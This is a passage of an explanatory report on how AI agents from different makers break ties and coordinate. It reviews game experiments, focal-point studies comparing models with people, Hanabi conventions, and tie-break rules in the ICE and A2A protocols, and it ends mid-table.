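Weaker models did much worse. GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged 8 and 4 when paired with each other in the two Test-time kitchens. In nine-card Yokai with perfect memory, Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.7 and 3.6, all below other-play. The researchers tested the Chinese models Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only on Overcooked V2, where both beat the best trained agents in all six kitchens.

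Chirra and colleagues also tested programs by GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Astra and Fable in two new kitchens they designed, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, for which no model could have seen a solution. Programs by the same model averaged 45 to 69 when paired with each other in Block Grid and 59 to 77 in Pipeline Cook. Agents trained by self-play averaged 31 and 36 when paired with agents from other training runs. With the partners they trained with, they scored 90 in Block Grid, more than any model's programs scored with copies of themselves, and 80 in Pipeline Cook, about the same as Astra's and Fable's programs with copies of themselves.

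### Why the two verdicts differ

Chirra and colleagues used newer models than Hayler and colleagues did. To see how much this mattered, they asked some of these models to write a program in a single step without testing it, as Hayler and colleagues' agents had done. Astra's untested programs still did better across runs than the strongest trained agents in nine of ten settings. Luna's were often useless and averaged −346 in one kitchen.

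Refinement also helped. In all 30 combinations of three models and ten settings, the final programs scored higher across runs than the first ones the models submitted for testing. In 25 of the 30, they also beat the programs written in a single step. Much of this gain probably came from basic competence. For example, between Luna's first and final attempts in Demo Cook Wide, the score between separate programs rose from 14 to 110, but the score with a copy also rose, from 23 to 112.

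In other cases, refining programs through play with copies of themselves also made them more compatible with other programs. Astra's first programs for Test-time Wide scored 176 with copies of themselves but only 36 with each other. The final programs scored 214 with copies and 177 with each other. One possible reason, based on the models' notes, is testing with varied partners. Fable wrote extra partners that used other signalling codes or worked at half speed, tested its program with them, and revised it when the program and a partner misinterpreted each other.

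But newer models and refinement do not fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both papers. In Cat and Dog, it relied on the light 89% of the time even at high reasoning effort. In Overcooked V2, it wrote programs that averaged at least 129 together in every kitchen. The comparison is imperfect because Sol played Cat and Dog as a text agent instead of writing programs, but it suggests that the choice of game matters a great deal.

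Cat and Dog allows only one attempt, so a wrong guess about the code is final, whereas a cook in Overcooked V2 has 400 steps and can learn from delivering the wrong dish. The safe option also gives up a smaller share of the reward in Overcooked V2. Pressing the recipe button and then delivering the right dish earns 20 − 5 = 15 points. Relying on a code that the partner shares with probability q earns 40q − 20 points on average, which is better only if q is above 87.5%, compared with 75% in Cat and Dog. Hayler and colleagues found that their agents were reluctant to give up reward for the safe option, and in Cat and Dog that option gives up half the prize.

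The papers also measure success differently. Hayler and colleagues compare their agents with the safe option, while Chirra and colleagues compare theirs with earlier training methods, which did very badly in some Overcooked V2 kitchens. A direct test would have the newer models write and refine programs for Cat and Dog, but Chirra and colleagues tested only Overcooked V2, Yokai and Hanabi.

### Do the models already share labels?

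The strongest objection to Chirra and colleagues' results is that the models may have shared a hidden convention. They had been trained on similar text and were given the same description of the game, which could have led them to make the same arbitrary choices without any agreement.

Models make many of the same choices. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to choose one answer from many equally valid ones. In one category, "oak" made up 95% of all answers, so two answers drawn at random match at least 0.95² ≈ 90% of the time. When the question was "Pick a word", 46% of answers were "serendipity", so two answers match at least 21% of the time. In 18 of 20 categories, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

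This agreement seems stronger among better models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of test results and 60% in another, about twice the baseline rate or more. More accurate models had more errors in common. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), which compares model and human responses to the same documents, also found that agreement increases with capability. In some cases, a rival company's model gave answers closer to GPT-5.4's than two answers from the older GPT-4o were to each other.

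These findings complicate one of Chirra and colleagues' results. The most capable models formed the best pairs, which could mean that they reason better about unfamiliar partners or that they are more similar to each other.

This hidden convention has limits. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) repeated the "Pick a word" question in 44 languages and found a different favourite in each, so two models with instructions in different languages could lose their common default. Shared favourites also don't settle every kind of tie. Hayler and colleagues' results show that a model can have a favourite tree but no fixed answer to whether a light means a cat or a dog. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of focal points, warns that agents may fail to coordinate if their models differ in what they find salient.

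The description of the game can supply labels too. Chirra and colleagues reworded the instructions for every run but kept the rules and the format of the observations, so all programs used the same recipe numbers, map directions and player numbers. Several programs relied on these. In two of Fable's programs for the Test-time kitchens, the informed cook stands on the left or uses the top counter for recipe 0, and stands on the right or uses lower counters for recipe 1. In one of Astra's programs for Pipeline Cook, the cook in seat 1 gives way when two cooks carrying equally important things block each other. This rule works with a stranger only if both developers number the seats the same way and both programs use the numbers the same way.

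Chirra and colleagues tested a narrower version of the objection, that the models remembered solutions to the benchmark. They asked four models to name the six kitchens, describe their rules, explain the coordination problem in each and draw the layouts. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

| Model | Kitchens named | Coordination strategies | Layouts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
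| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 6 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 of 6 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 of 6 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

Astra had almost no knowledge of the benchmark, but its programs averaged 170 over the six kitchens, close to the 176 averaged by Fable's programs. No model could draw a kitchen exactly, and results were also good in the new kitchens. Memorized solutions are therefore unlikely to explain the scores.

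But the probes do not address the broader objection that shared knowledge may have helped the models coordinate. A model that has never heard of Overcooked V2 may still associate 0 with the left or the top, and so may its partner. Chirra and colleagues did not try to measure how much this helped. They point out that people coordinating with strangers also rely on a shared understanding of what actions mean.

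One of Hayler and colleagues' games removes some of these labels. In Permuted Levers, two agents choose among five identical levers for ten rounds and earn a point each time they match. Each agent sees the levers in its own random numbering, so "lever 1" usually refers to a different lever for each agent. Each also sees which lever its partner pulled, translated into its own numbering. Random choices would earn 2 points on average. Programs written by different models earned about 5.5, so they could coordinate to some extent without shared names for the levers. They still had player numbers, which allow the rule "player 1 keeps pulling the same lever and player 2 copies it". That rule would earn 1/5 + 9 = 9.2 points on average.

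### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A stronger test would extend this idea to everything in the description that could serve as a label. Each developer's model would receive its own copy of the game, with names, lists, recipe numbers and player numbers in a random order, and possibly with the kitchens rotated or mirrored. When the agents met, a program would translate between the copies, as in Treutlein and colleagues' label-free game. The same models would also get the same amount of time to write programs for a version with common labels.

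The ten-round version of Cat and Dog shows what such an experiment could reveal. Suppose that two agents both use one of these strategies:

| Strategy | Average total with common labels | Average total with separate labels |
|---|---|---|
| Use a fixed alphabetical code in every round | 100 | 0 |
| Reveal the answer in every round | 50 | 50 |
| Signal in round 1 while Bob ends the round, then use the code he has learned | 90.5 | 90.5 |

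With separate labels, two programs that choose alphabetically agree half the time, earning 100, and clash the other half, losing 100. The other strategies are unaffected. A large drop in the score between different developers' programs would therefore show that they had relied on shared labels. Their scores with copies of themselves should stay the same if both copies use the same labels, so the researchers could distinguish reliance on shared labels from the game having become harder to understand.

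The experiment should include a game with one attempt and ten equal, unlabeled levers. No method can make the models match more than one time in ten in that game, so a higher score would mean the researchers had overlooked a label. The experiment should also include game descriptions in different languages, and new games to rule out remembered solutions.

Even this would not remove everything that models share. The third strategy in the table works only if Alice keeps her code fixed while Bob learns it, and two models may both write programs that assume this because they were trained on similar advice. Researchers could test for such habits by pairing the programs with partners from a different source, such as programs that people wrote without help from a language model. If the models' programs adapted to these partners as well as they adapt to each other, similar training would be a less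 likely explanation for their success.

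## Can people and AI agents break ties together?

A delivery robot also meets nurses, patients and visitors in the corridor. Its developer cannot choose how they were trained, so the robot has to anticipate which option will stand out to them.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, measured how well people break ties with each other. They put the same questions to two groups. The 88 people in one group could give any answer they liked, while the 90 people in the other each tried to give the same answer as an unknown partner.

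| Question | Most common free answer | Most common answer when trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Any year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) |
| Any colour | Blue (39%) | Red (59%) |
| Any boy's name | John (9%) | John (50%) |
| Any positive number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) |
| Heads or tails | Heads (76%) | Heads (87%) |

When people were trying to match, they switched from their own favourites, blue and 7, to red and 1, but they still often failed. A robot that always gave the most common answer would match a randomly chosen person 59% of the time on colours and 87% on heads or tails. With the corridor payoffs used earlier, a robot needs to be more than 75% sure of its partner's choice, so only heads would be worth the risk.

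Researchers usually summarise such results with the coordination index, the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If n people answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is

Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

In Schelling's survey, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails, so the chance that two respondents picked at random made the same choice is (36 × 35 + 6 × 5)/(42 × 41), or about 0.75. The normalised index multiplies this chance by the number of options, so that random choice scores about 1 however many options there are. With five options, the highest possible score is 5.

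### Guessing what others would pick, or reasoning as a team

Economists have two main explanations for how people break ties together. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, people predict what someone would pick without thinking hard, and pick the same thing. More sophisticated people predict what those people will pick, and so on. According to the theory of team reasoning, people ask "what should we choose?" and look for a rule that would work well if both people followed it.

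The two explanations predict different choices in the game with nine levers that pay 1 and one that pays 0.9. A player who expects an unthinking partner to pull at random pulls one of the nine, as k-level agents do. Players who reason as a team notice that they cannot tell the nine apart, so they pull the 0.9 lever, as other-play agents do.

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested both theories on about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. There were 14 multiple-choice questions for each city and three kinds of instruction. "Pick" meant choosing freely, "guess" meant predicting another participant's choice, and "coordinate" meant trying to choose the same option as a partner. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* lists the average normalised index for each:

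| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

If people coordinate only by predicting each other, they should do about as well at guessing as at coordinating. They roughly did in Nottingham, where the results supported cognitive hierarchy theory. In Amsterdam, people coordinated much better than they guessed, and the results strongly supported team reasoning. Even in Nottingham, two people matched only about 44% of the time (a score of 2.18 with five options).

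People do not always reason as a team when it would help them. In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) studied games with three stable outcomes. Two were mirror images, so the best choice for a team was always the third. People were more likely to reason their way to it if it divided the rewards more equally than the others did, and less likely if the other two were better for the players. The lever that pays 0.9 is likewise worse for the players than the levers that pay 1, so a person might well try for one of those instead.

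It is also unclear whether developers could encourage team reasoning by presenting a robot as a teammate. *Testing team reasoning* used games whose options differed only in their payoffs. People who felt closer to their group chose the options consistent with team reasoning somewhat more often, but the correlation was only 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. An attempt to strengthen group feeling did not have the expected effect.

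### Language models and the same questions

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) asked more than 20 models the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orderings of the options. The main comparison pooled the answers of seven models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI whose reasoning the researchers could read in full.

The models agreed with each other more than people did when they could pick freely, probably because people have varied tastes. When the task was to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

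Three of the Nottingham questions show what went wrong:

| Options | What people mostly chose when coordinating | What the models tended to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Two different answers |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Whichever came first in the list |
| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy | Money | Chocolate |

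The researchers sorted the answers by what might make each one stand out. In Nottingham, people drew on several features, while the models mostly chose options that were in some way central among the others. Some models wrote that they had picked the first item because another language model would probably do the same, but picking the first item does not help when each model sees the list in a different order.

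OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B coordinated no better at its medium and high reasoning settings than at its low one. It often wrote an elaborate argument and then picked the first option anyway. When the options were the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, while people asked to guess mostly chose 2000.

The researchers tried three changes to the instructions. Asking for the option that differed most from the others had little effect overall, as did giving the models a list of features that make an option stand out. The third change was to tell the models that they were from Nottingham, that their partner was a person from Nottingham, and that they should consider what both would like. With this "culture" prompt, the pooled models matched or surpassed people in both cities. On the question about times of the week, they chose Saturday night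 almost every time and scored 4.74 out of 5.

The culture prompt also said that the partner was a person, while the original instructions said it was another language model. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from telling the model that its partner was a person, which a developer could do without mentioning culture.

### Do the models match people, or only each other?

Models with a high coordination index agree among themselves, but they may agree on something that people would not choose. For example, when the researchers asked which of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario was most different from the others, the models nearly always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. They scored 2.86 for coordination, almost the same as people's 2.88. But people had mostly chosen Florida, so a person and a model would usually have failed to match.

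In a more direct test, the researchers mixed answers from people with answers from GPT-oss-120B and compared the mixture's normalised index with that of people alone.

| Change in the index when coordinating | Original instructions | Most different option | List of features | Culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | −0.54 | 0.01 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| Nottingham | −0.87 | −1.04 | −0.66 | −0.49 |

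These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a person and the model would match. If half the answers in the mixture come from each, a random pair consists of two people a quarter of the time, two copies of the model a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. Let H, M and X be the normalised indices for these three kinds of pair. The index of the whole mixture is then

H/4 + M/4 + X/2.

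For Nottingham with the original instructions, H is 2.18 and the mixture scores 2.18 − 0.87 = 1.31. Since M cannot be much below 1, X can be at most about 1.03. A person and the model therefore matched barely more often, if at all, than they would have by choosing at random.

With the culture prompt, the same calculation puts X at about 1.8 at most. If the model agreed with itself as much as the Llama and Qwen models did under that prompt, X would be close to 1 again. The prompt closed the gap in how well models coordinate with each other, but this model still had trouble matching people from Nottingham.

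People and models do better when the layout of a problem suggests an answer. The same paper uses the Bargaining Table, a game on a nine-by-nine board with a square for each player and several disks of different values. Each player privately assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they agree on a disk, the player they assigned it to gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of that value, so players want the disks for themselves but also need to avoid disputes.

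An earlier study had recorded the choices of 93 university students, so the researchers could work out how other strategies would have scored with them. The table shows both players' combined score with the strategy in each of the two seats.

| Partner for the recorded players | Combined score in seat 1 | Combined score in seat 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A program that claims every disk | 26 | 30 |
| A language model | 61 | 61 |
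| A program that gives each disk to the nearer player | 66 | 76 |

Two people playing together scored 51. The nearest-player program did best because both players can see who is closer to a disk, and many people evidently leave a disk to the other player when that player is closer. The language model came close to following this rule without being told to.

Playing with the weaker model lowered the person's earnings but not the model's. With the original instructions, the smaller GPT-oss-20B and the larger GPT-oss-120B both earned about 28.5 when playing as blue. The person averaged 18.8 with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one, a difference that a developer would have missed by looking only at its own agent's score.

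### Hanabi with human-style partners

In all these games, people had at most a common culture to help them coordinate. Experienced Hanabi players, by contrast, often agree on what hints mean before they start, and a newcomer has to know the agreement. One well-known set of conventions comes from the H-Group, a community that teaches them in numbered levels.

Chirra and colleagues tested agents with two kinds of stand-in for human players. Members of the Hanabi community wrote the first, the Will-Hanabi bot, which can follow the H-Group's Level 1 conventions. The second kind comes from AH2AC2, a benchmark that Dizdarević and colleagues introduced in 2025 to make tests of human–AI coordination cheaper and easier to repeat. Its bots learned from more than 147,000 human games.

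The table shows average two-player scores out of 25. A game scores zero if the players lose all their lives. The 2020 test of other-play with people did not use this rule, so its scores are not comparable with these.

| Agent | With other runs of the same method | With the AH2AC2 bots | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Strong entropy bonus | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
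| Off-belief learning, four levels | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, six levels | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same model, given the Level 1 conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |

The entropy bonus again made agents from separate training runs compatible, but it did not improve play with human-style bots. The score with the AH2AC2 bots was slightly lower than for ordinary self-play, although the difference is within the margin of error.

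Similarly, the two versions of off-belief learning scored almost equally well across runs but differed by nearly five points with the AH2AC2 bots. The versions used different training algorithms and numbers of levels, so the table does not show which caused the gap.

Methods of this kind make agents compatible by removing arbitrary choices, but human players have made such choices and kept them. An agent that interprets hints only literally will miss what a human-style partner means by them, and may give hints that the partner misinterprets.

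Written documentation can give AI models the shared convention they lack. Chirra and colleagues gave the models the H-Group's Level 1 documentation, including worked examples, which the models turned into programs. Fable's average score with the Will-Hanabi bot rose from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that two copies of the bot score together. GPT-5.6 Sol's average rose from 7.42 to 18.54. The programs could also perform a "finesse", in which a player works out from a hint to somebody else that one of their own unseen cards is playable.

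The models already knew something about the conventions. When Chirra and colleagues tested four models on the Level 1 conventions, the models earned 83% to 89% of the available points for recalling them, but only 42% to 75% for applying them to example situations. This prior knowledge may be why Fable's programs, even without the document, did better with the Will-Hanabi bot than any of the trained agents did. It also suggests that the document helped partly by settling which convention to use, since a player who knows a convention still has to know whether the partner is following it.

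With the AH2AC2 bots, the same document made no consistent difference. The average score fell slightly for Fable and Claude Opus 5, and rose slightly for Astra and Sol. The AH2AC2 bots learned from a large collection of human games, so their play may not fit any one level of the H-Group's system.

### Teaching a written convention to a trained network

The programs follow conventions well, but they score about four points less than the best trained agents when each plays with its own kind. Chirra and colleagues suggest that it is hard to write code that draws all the right conclusions from a long history of play. A neural network can learn to do this over billions of steps, but it has no direct way to use a written convention.

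Their hybrid method combines the two. A language model first writes a program that follows the Level 1 conventions. A neural network then trains in self-play, using the standard algorithm with a strong entropy bonus. In each situation, the program also indicates the move it would make, and the network pays a penalty if it considered that move unlikely. The network minimises

L = L_SP + λ × E[−log π(a_code | τ)].

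Here L_SP is the usual self-play objective, written so that lower is better. The variable τ is the history of play, a_code is the program's move, and π is the probability the network gives that move. Chirra and colleagues set λ to 0.2.

The penalty is small when the network gives the program's move a high probability. At 90%, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.105, or about 0.02. At 10%, it is about 0.46. The network can therefore depart from the program where doing so earns enough extra points. When several conventions would work equally well, the penalty breaks the tie in favor of the program's, whereas self-play alone would settle on one at random.

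| Agent | With other runs of the same method | With the AH2AC2 bots | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid based on Astra's program | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid based on Fable's program | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

These scores with both kinds of bot are the highest in the comparison, and the hybrids lost almost no performance when they played with each other. They did better with the Will-Hanabi bot than it does with a copy of itself, presumably because they made fewer mistakes while following the same convention. Both hybrids learned from programs that had the written conventions, so it is unclear how much of the gain with the AH2AC2 bots came from the conventions.

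All these partners are bots standing in for people. Chirra and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings. Unlike a person, a bot that has finished training does not learn its partner's habits over an evening, lose patience or misremember a hint. A person might do better than the bot by adapting to the agent, or worse by giving up on it.

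The Yokai results also don't show how well a person and a program would play together. In the nine-card version with imperfect memory, pairs of people averaged 5.7 points over 25 games. Fable's programs averaged 6.9 with each other and Astra's averaged 6.5, so both sets of programs played better together than people did.

### How people rate AI teammates

Studies with live participants show that a good score is not enough to make people want an AI partner. Siu and colleagues also asked participants in their 2021 Hanabi experiment for their opinions. The other-play agent, which had learned to play, scored about as well as the hand-written program. But people clearly preferred the hand-written program on nearly every measure, and generally viewed the other-play agent negatively.

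In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues had people play the original Overcooked with agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play, which uses partners of varied skill. People scored higher with these agents than with agents trained by self-play, and preferred them. However, the original Overcooked contains few real ties, and agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play often failed in Teiletche and colleagues' landmark game, which is a pure tie.

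In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 501 people play a coin-collecting game with trained agents. People's impressions of how warm and competent an agent was helped predict which agents they preferred, even after accounting for the scores. The players' interests partly conflicted in this game, so warmth may matter less when both players only want to match.

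These ratings matter for ties because a person has to decide whether to rely on a partner's signals. If hospital staff find a robot's behaviour hard to interpret, they may stop and wait whenever they see it, even if it follows a good rule.

### Partners from different cultures

An agent that has learned one group's habits may be a poor partner for another group. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* notes that its culture prompt brings models closer to a particular population, not to people in general. With that prompt and high reasoning, GPT-oss-120B often chose the year 1978 because Nottingham's football club, Nottingham Forest, won the league that year. That choice could help it coordinate with a local supporter but would mean nothing to most visitors.

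Some conventions also survive because they set a group apart. In the 1960s, many young people wore their hair long while their parents wore theirs short, and members of each generation coordinated with one another by differing from the other generation. An agent cannot assume that a habit common in one group will be at least somewhat common in another, because the other group may deliberately do the opposite.

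Evidence about how AI agents cope with such differences is thin. The Amsterdam and Nottingham studies used different questions, so they do not show how the two groups would answer the same one. The Hanabi results come closer to comparing groups, because a document that aligned programs with one community's bot did not reliably help them play with bots trained on a wider range of players.

An agent that serves several groups of people can treat each group as a type of partner, as in ad hoc teamwork. If two groups behave like the right-keepers and left-keepers in the earlier corridor example, a robot meeting someone for the first time should keep right only if it is more than about 81% sure that the person is a right-keeper. Otherwise it should slow down.

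## What should builders of multi-vendor agent systems conclude?

Suppose a hospital buys delivery robots from two makers, and software agents from several others to handle orders, schedules and records. Its engineers can start by listing where agents may face a tie. They also need to separate matching problems from splitting problems, because a rule that solves one kind can make the other worse.

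| Situation | Kind of problem | A difference or label the agents could use |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents claim one task | Splitting | Which claim reached the task list first |
| Two agents edit one file | Splitting | Which edit reached the file store first |
| Each agent waits for the other to act | Splitting | Which agent started the exchange |
| Two vehicles meet on a road with room for one | Splitting | Which vehicle is nearer to a passing place |
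| Two agents need a common folder layout | Matching | The layout of the existing files |
| Two agents describe positions on a map | Matching | A coordinate system that one of them has defined |

The entries in the last column help only if all the makers use them the same way. On the narrow road, one maker might program the vehicle nearer to a passing place to reverse, while another might program it to keep going.

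Software agents can face several of these ties in one job. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of coding agents that can each see only some of a project's files. The agents have to agree on where new files go, which coding conventions to follow and which versions of shared packages to use.

### How internet calls settle who is in charge

Makers of internet calling software have faced a similar splitting problem for years. Two devices on a video call may have several possible network routes between them, and one device has to make the final choice. Many products find a route with a standard called Interactive Connectivity Establishment (ICE). *RFC 8445* (Keranen, 2018) sets out its rules.

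ICE gives one device the "controlling" role, which includes choosing the route, and the other the "controlled" role. By default, the device that started the process takes control. If one device has the full version of ICE and the other has a reduced version called "lite", the device with the full version takes control.

Both devices can still end up with the same role, for example when a third party sets up the call. Each device therefore holds a random 64-bit number and sends it, along with its current role, in every message that tests a route. If the roles conflict, the device with the larger number takes control.

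Suppose devices A and B have both taken the controlling role, and A's number is 9 and B's is 4. If A's message arrives first, B switches to the controlled role because its number is smaller. If B's message arrives first, A keeps its role and replies with an error code that requires B to switch. Either way, A ends up in the controlling role. If both devices have instead taken the controlled role, the one with the larger number switches to controlling.

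The numbers will almost never be equal, but the standard covers that case too. The device that receives a message with an equal number takes or keeps control. If both devices send each other such a message at the same time, they may both switch roles and still be in conflict. ICE requires a device to change its number when an error makes it switch, so the numbers will almost certainly differ at the next comparison.

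Comparing two random 64-bit numbers is like comparing two series of 64 coin tosses. Each binary digit is one toss, and the first digit that differs decides which number is larger. Two robots that toss coins at a gap may need several rounds before their tosses differ, but devices that exchange 64-bit numbers can compare up to 64 rounds at once.

The roles can then break other ties. Each route joins an address on one device to an address on the other, and both devices rank the routes with the same formula. If G is the priority of the controlling device's address and D is the priority of the controlled device's address, the route's priority is

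2³² × min(G, D) + 2 × max(G, D) + (1 if G > D, otherwise 0).

Without the last term, a route with G = 5 and D = 3 would tie with a route with G = 3 and D = 5. The last term ranks the first route higher, and both devices get the same ranking because they know which of them is in control.

### Random numbers, random waiting or fixed identifiers

"The larger number takes control" is a convention, since "the smaller number takes control" would work just as well. Two products that use opposite versions will fail to coordinate. Suppose robot A's maker lets the larger number enter the gap first, and robot B's maker lets the smaller one enter first. If A draws the larger number, both robots enter, and if B does, both wait. Drawing new numbers doesn't help, so they do worse than two robots with no rule that each toss a coin to decide whether to enter, which succeed half the time. A published standard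 prevents this by fixing the direction of the rule.

The exchange also depends on test messages. Two lite devices never send them, so they cannot compare numbers. If both take the controlling role, ICE relies on the separate system that set up the call to resolve the conflict.

Agents can break ties by waiting for random times, without exchanging numbers. Early Ethernet networks, in which many computers shared one cable, used this method. When two computers transmitted at once, each stopped and waited for a random time before trying again, and the range of possible waits grew after repeated collisions.

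The drawback is delay. Suppose two robots each wait a random whole number of seconds from 0 to 9, and the one with the shorter wait enters the gap. They choose the same number one time in ten, and the shorter wait averages 2.85 seconds. If they choose from 0 to 99 instead, they choose the same number only one time in a hundred, but the shorter wait averages about 33 seconds.

Agents can break ties by comparing fixed identifiers, without random choices or waiting, provided that they can see the identifiers and no two are the same. Many office networks choose the switch with the lowest identifier as the lead. An administrator can set part of the identifier. If nobody does, the lead may go to an old, slow switch, because the rest of the identifier is unrelated to performance. Fixed identifiers also make the same product win every time, whereas random numbers give each side an equal chance.

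### What the Agent2Agent protocol settles

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open communication protocol for AI agents from different vendors that cannot see each other's internal workings. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it standardises four objects. An agent card describes an agent and how to reach it, a task is a unit of work, a message carries text or data, and an artifact is what a task produces.

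The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes one agent the client, which asks for work, and the other the server, which does it. These roles prevent several ties. Only the server may create the identifier for a new task, so the two agents cannot give the same task different identifiers. The server also lists its connection methods in order of preference, and the client must choose the first one it supports, so both use the same method. If several clients follow one task, they all receive its updates in the same order.

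These rules cover the relationship between a server and its client. The specification's sections on operations, data, workflows, authentication and discovery contain no rule for deciding between two clients whose tasks conflict.

Suppose a ward's agent and the pharmacy's agent both notice that the ward is short of saline, and each asks the robot dispatcher for a delivery. The dispatcher creates two tasks with different identifiers and sends two robots. The protocol lets a server use message identifiers to recognise a repeated message, but that doesn't help here because the requests are separate messages from separate clients.

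The ward's agent may not be able to find the duplicate by itself. Version 1.0 of the protocol added a way to list tasks, but the Agentic AI Foundation explains that each caller sees only the tasks it has permission to see. The dispatcher can see both requests, so its developer would have to write the rule for merging them.

Two agents can also be each other's clients. For example, the ward's agent might ask the pharmacy's agent to confirm a dose while the pharmacy's agent asks the ward's agent to confirm the same dose. If each waits for the other's answer before replying, neither will ever reply. The client and server roles cannot break this tie because each agent has both.

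Edits to one document raise a similar problem. According to A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task*, a finished task cannot restart, so each revision is a new task that produces a new artifact. The client has to track which version is the latest because the specification does not cover this. One client can do that, but two clients from different companies may disagree about which version is the latest.

Vendors can add a tie-break rule without changing the core protocol. The A2A Protocol lets an agent card list extensions, each with a unique identifier, and mark any of them as required. A client that does not support a required extension gets an error. Several vendors could publish a rule such as "the larger number goes first" as an extension, and their agents would find out before starting work whether a partner supported it. An incompatible change to the rule would need a new identifier, and agents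 must not fall back to an older version automatically. These safeguards would make two agents much less likely to follow opposite rules unknowingly.

### Can agents settle the rest by talking?

Davidson and colleagues argue that no protocol can cover every situation in advance, and that nobody can force all parties to use one. Agents will therefore have to settle some matters in conversation. The researchers tested this with mazes on a six-by-six grid. Two language models each received a copy of the maze with about half the cells hidden, and together the copies showed the whole maze. The models had up to 50 turns to talk and had to agree on each move before making it. They had no prescribed message format or agreed coordinate system.

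Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models alone and with copies of themselves, and a smaller selection in mixed pairs. The score was the share of the distance to the goal that the pair covered, so 1 meant they reached it. Almost every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone, even though the lone model also received its map in two halves.

One conversation between two copies of Grok 3 failed because their coordinate conventions didn't match. The first copy gave each cell's row and then its column, without saying so, and the second read the column first. The start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) are the same in either order, so neither point revealed the mistake. One more sentence, such as "the cell to the right of the start is (1, 2)", could have made the order clear.

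The model that sent the first message strongly influenced how the pair communicated. OpenAI's o3 usually began by defining a coordinate system, stating where the start was and requesting the missing cells. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini explained its symbols but did not propose a coordinate system. Together, they scored 0.77 when o3 sent the first message and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In the second case, o3 partly copied its partner's style and no longer tried to establish the whole map.

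Improving the opening message may be an inexpensive way to help agents coordinate. When Davidson and colleagues had o3 write only the opening message and then replaced it with a weaker model, pairs of weak models scored substantially higher, although o3 had seen only half the maze and could not have given them the solution. Bringing o3 in later helped less. Builders could get some of the same benefit from a standard opening message that defines coordinates, units and names.

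The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies of one model than between different models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. However, Grok 3 mini scored almost as well with models from other companies as with a copy of itself, partly because it challenged wrong moves instead of giving in.

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, a follow-up by Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), compared free conversation with very short messages. When each agent received its partner's full response, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 nano solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4 nano solved more than 85% when it could see the whole map. A maze counted as solved only if every move was correct, which is a stricter measure than Davidson and colleagues' score.

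In another condition, agents sent only the probability that each of the four directions was the right next move. Raw probabilities were often no more useful than naming a move. The researchers trained a small program to correct the probabilities, using results from 100 other mazes. For example, if a model was right only 60% of the time when it reported 90%, the program could lower the figure. After four rounds of messages, this correction at least doubled the success rate of each of the four models tested.

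Much of the improvement may be specific to these mazes. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, and for GPT-5.4 nano, a simple rule that replaced any preference for up or left worked about as well as the trained program. All four models also came from OpenAI.

The short messages also removed the kind of tie that the two copies of Grok 3 failed to resolve. "Up" and "right" meant the same thing to both agents, so they did not need to agree on coordinates. The follow-up therefore mainly tests how well agents combine what they know once they share labels. Even then, the agents solved far fewer mazes than small networks trained for the task, so shared labels are not enough for good teamwork.

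### What each remedy needs

The table compares the main ways to break a tie between products from different makers.

| Remedy | What the agents need | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
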